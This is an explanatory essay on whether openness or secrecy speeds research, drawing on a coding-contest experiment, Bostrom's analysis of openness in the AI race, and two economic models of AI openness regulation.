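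Tao described an incentive, but nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians share less. The Navier–Stokes case is ambiguous, because OpenAI might have tried the problem without the rumours. The same AI systems also produce theorems much faster than people did, so mathematics could speed up for some time even if researchers became more secretive. The danger is that fewer people would then suggest good new problems.

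Mathematicians have worked both openly and in secret. Akcigit and Liu describe the Polymath Project, in which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people solved a more general version of it, partly because they didn't have to repeat each other's failed attempts. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months to hide what he was doing. Openness might have produced a proof sooner, but Wiles might not have spent eight years on the problem if he had expected somebody else to finish it first.

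### A contest with and without sharing

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this trade-off in an experiment. They gave 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists two weeks to write a program to analyse genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The problem came from researchers at Harvard Medical School. The contest ran on TopCoder, a site for programming competitions, and a computer scored every program.

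The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first could see everyone's scores but nobody else's code until the end. The second group could read and reuse each program as soon as somebody submitted it. The third kept its code private for a week and then shared all of it.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. The five best programmers shared all of it when code was private. When code was open, they shared half, and the rest went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

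| | Private until the end | Private for a week, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 of 245 | 43 of 244 | 33 of 244 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (highest in the contest = 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing code immediately reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 when code stayed private. Three experts classified the programs by which of ten techniques they combined, and the open group had tried fewer combinations because its members converged on approaches that were already doing well. Yet it wrote by far the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the private group. The open group's median score was no higher, so the gain was among the better programs.

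Boudreau and Lakhani ran each rule only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The third group makes this less likely because it fell between the other two on participation, number of programs, variety of approaches and best score, though its other scores did not follow this pattern. The researchers still warn that openness will not always produce better results. Their problem rewarded small improvements that a computer could measure immediately. On a problem where the most promising approach eventually leads nowhere, an open group could settle on it early and get stuck, and only the private group might have tried the approach that works.

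AI research includes both kinds of problem. Making a known training recipe more efficient is rather like the contest, because researchers can combine many small gains. Finding something like the transformer probably depends more on people trying different things. Secrecy could therefore slow the improvement of existing methods while doing less harm, or even some good, in the search for new ones, though nobody has tested this in AI.

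A contestant risked about 14 hours of work, whereas an AI company may risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a project, so its spending could fall much further than the contestants' effort did if it expected to share the results. Everyone in the open group had to share, so each programmer could read the others' code, but a company that publishes alone does not see its competitors' work in return.

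### Openness and the AI race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between one laboratory choosing to publish more than is profitable and a law or custom pushing every laboratory to publish. In the first case, rivals learn something for free and still have their own reasons to do research, and Bostrom thought this would probably speed up progress, especially in theory and methods. In the second, firms also lose some of the profit that pays for research, and he thought the effect on speed could go either way.

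Even without secrecy, firms would have some reasons to do research. Copying takes time, so an inventor gets a head start. Some firms own assets that their inventions make more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a better way to extract ore can profit from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Firms also do research to build the skill they need to use other people's research.

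Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on speed, and he worried more about how close the race would become. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. A less careful rival could then overtake a leader that paused for, say, six months after finishing a very powerful AI system to develop and test ways of controlling it. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques much more clearly than openness about algorithms.

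Some of his premises are now out of date. In 2017 he could describe most leading developers as highly open, and he thought opening up existing research would have a small effect because so much was already public. The leading companies now withhold much more, so publishing what they know would probably make more difference than it would have in 2017. He also thought companies had a reason to be open because talented researchers want to publish, but secretive companies have still hired well.

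Mertens and colleagues attributed a large role to compute, which fits his claim about computing power, but Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests that companies still differ in what they know.

Publication has not clearly narrowed the gap between open and closed models either. Open models fell further behind after DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, though one published recipe is limited evidence.

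The race is close even with a good deal of secrecy. Six months of safety work, as in Bostrom's example, would use up many of the leads researchers have measured. Anthropic has announced a much shorter delay, of at least six weeks, for its next pretraining run.

Bostrom also suggested that a laboratory could start open and close later, when openness became dangerous. But he noted that a policy the laboratory can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI has since followed roughly this path. Openness was part of its brand when Bostrom wrote, but it had closed by the time of GPT-4, more because of competition than because of the safety concerns Bostrom had in mind.

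His view about speed is the hardest to check. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic came when companies were already secretive, so progress can evidently speed up despite secrecy. But more openness might have made progress faster still.

### Rules that require openness

In two recent mathematical models of government rules that require or reward openness, the quality of the developer's AI model is fixed. They therefore show how a rule changes what the developer releases and charges, and how much other firms do with the AI model, but not whether the rule would lead the developer to build a weaker one or none at all.

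*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialist firm adapting a developer's general-purpose AI model to a particular use. The developer chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, but the developer gives up fees, gains only reputation in return and has to pay for documentation and safety work. A regulator sets an openness threshold above which the AI model counts as open source, and a penalty for falling short.

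Without a rule, developers generally keep stronger AI models more closed, because they can earn a lot from them without a specialist's improvements. The table applies the researchers' formulas to invented values. In this example, the model earns 1 unit of revenue before adaptation. The developer gets half the revenue if the model is closed, or reputation worth half the revenue if it is fully open. Hosting a closed model costs a tenth of its revenue.

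| Rule | Profit if nearly closed | Profit if it just meets the threshold | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | n/a | Stay nearly closed |
| Threshold 0.2, penalty 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Disclose just enough |
| Threshold 1, penalty 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.28 | Stay nearly closed and pay |
| Threshold 1, penalty 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.28 | Release nothing |

With these values, a modest requirement produces some disclosure. A demand for full openness with the same penalty produces almost none, because the developer would rather pay. Raising the penalty then drives the AI model off the market. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model's starting performance determines whether moving the threshold or raising the penalty changes the developer's behaviour more. A single rule for every developer could therefore affect leaders and followers quite differently.

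*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds prices and a later competitor. A developer charges another company to use its AI model, and the company adapts it for users, gaining experience that makes the model cheaper to adapt in future. Then a rival developer arrives. Anything the first developer has disclosed helps the company adapt the first model, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

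If experience with the AI model matters a great deal, the first developer charges a low fee and discloses a fair amount. The company then uses the model heavily and learns enough about it to make staying worthwhile when the rival arrives. If experience matters somewhat less, the developer charges a high fee and discloses less, to make leaving harder. If it matters very little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee until the rival arrives, and then lets the company leave.

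A law requiring full openness would not affect the last kind of developer, which is already fully open. It could backfire with a developer that charges a low fee. In the competitive market that Xu and colleagues study, full disclosure makes the rival so attractive that the first developer can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it. The customer may then invest less in adapting the AI model, even though each improvement is easier to make.

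Later, the company benefits because it can adapt the rival's AI model more cheaply. If the early loss is greater than the later gain, Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap". Otherwise the law leaves total welfare the same or higher. The trap can disappear if the company can keep its experience when it switches developers, because the first developer then finds it harder to keep it as a customer even without the law.

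Full openness is an extreme case. The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require only certain documents, which reveal much less than a full release would. Companies also change their policies without being legally required to. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. If a law had required Meta to release the weights, it might have complied, paid a penalty or offered Muse Spark only inside its own products. It might also have spent less on building the model. That possibility worried Arrow, and neither of these analyses covers it.
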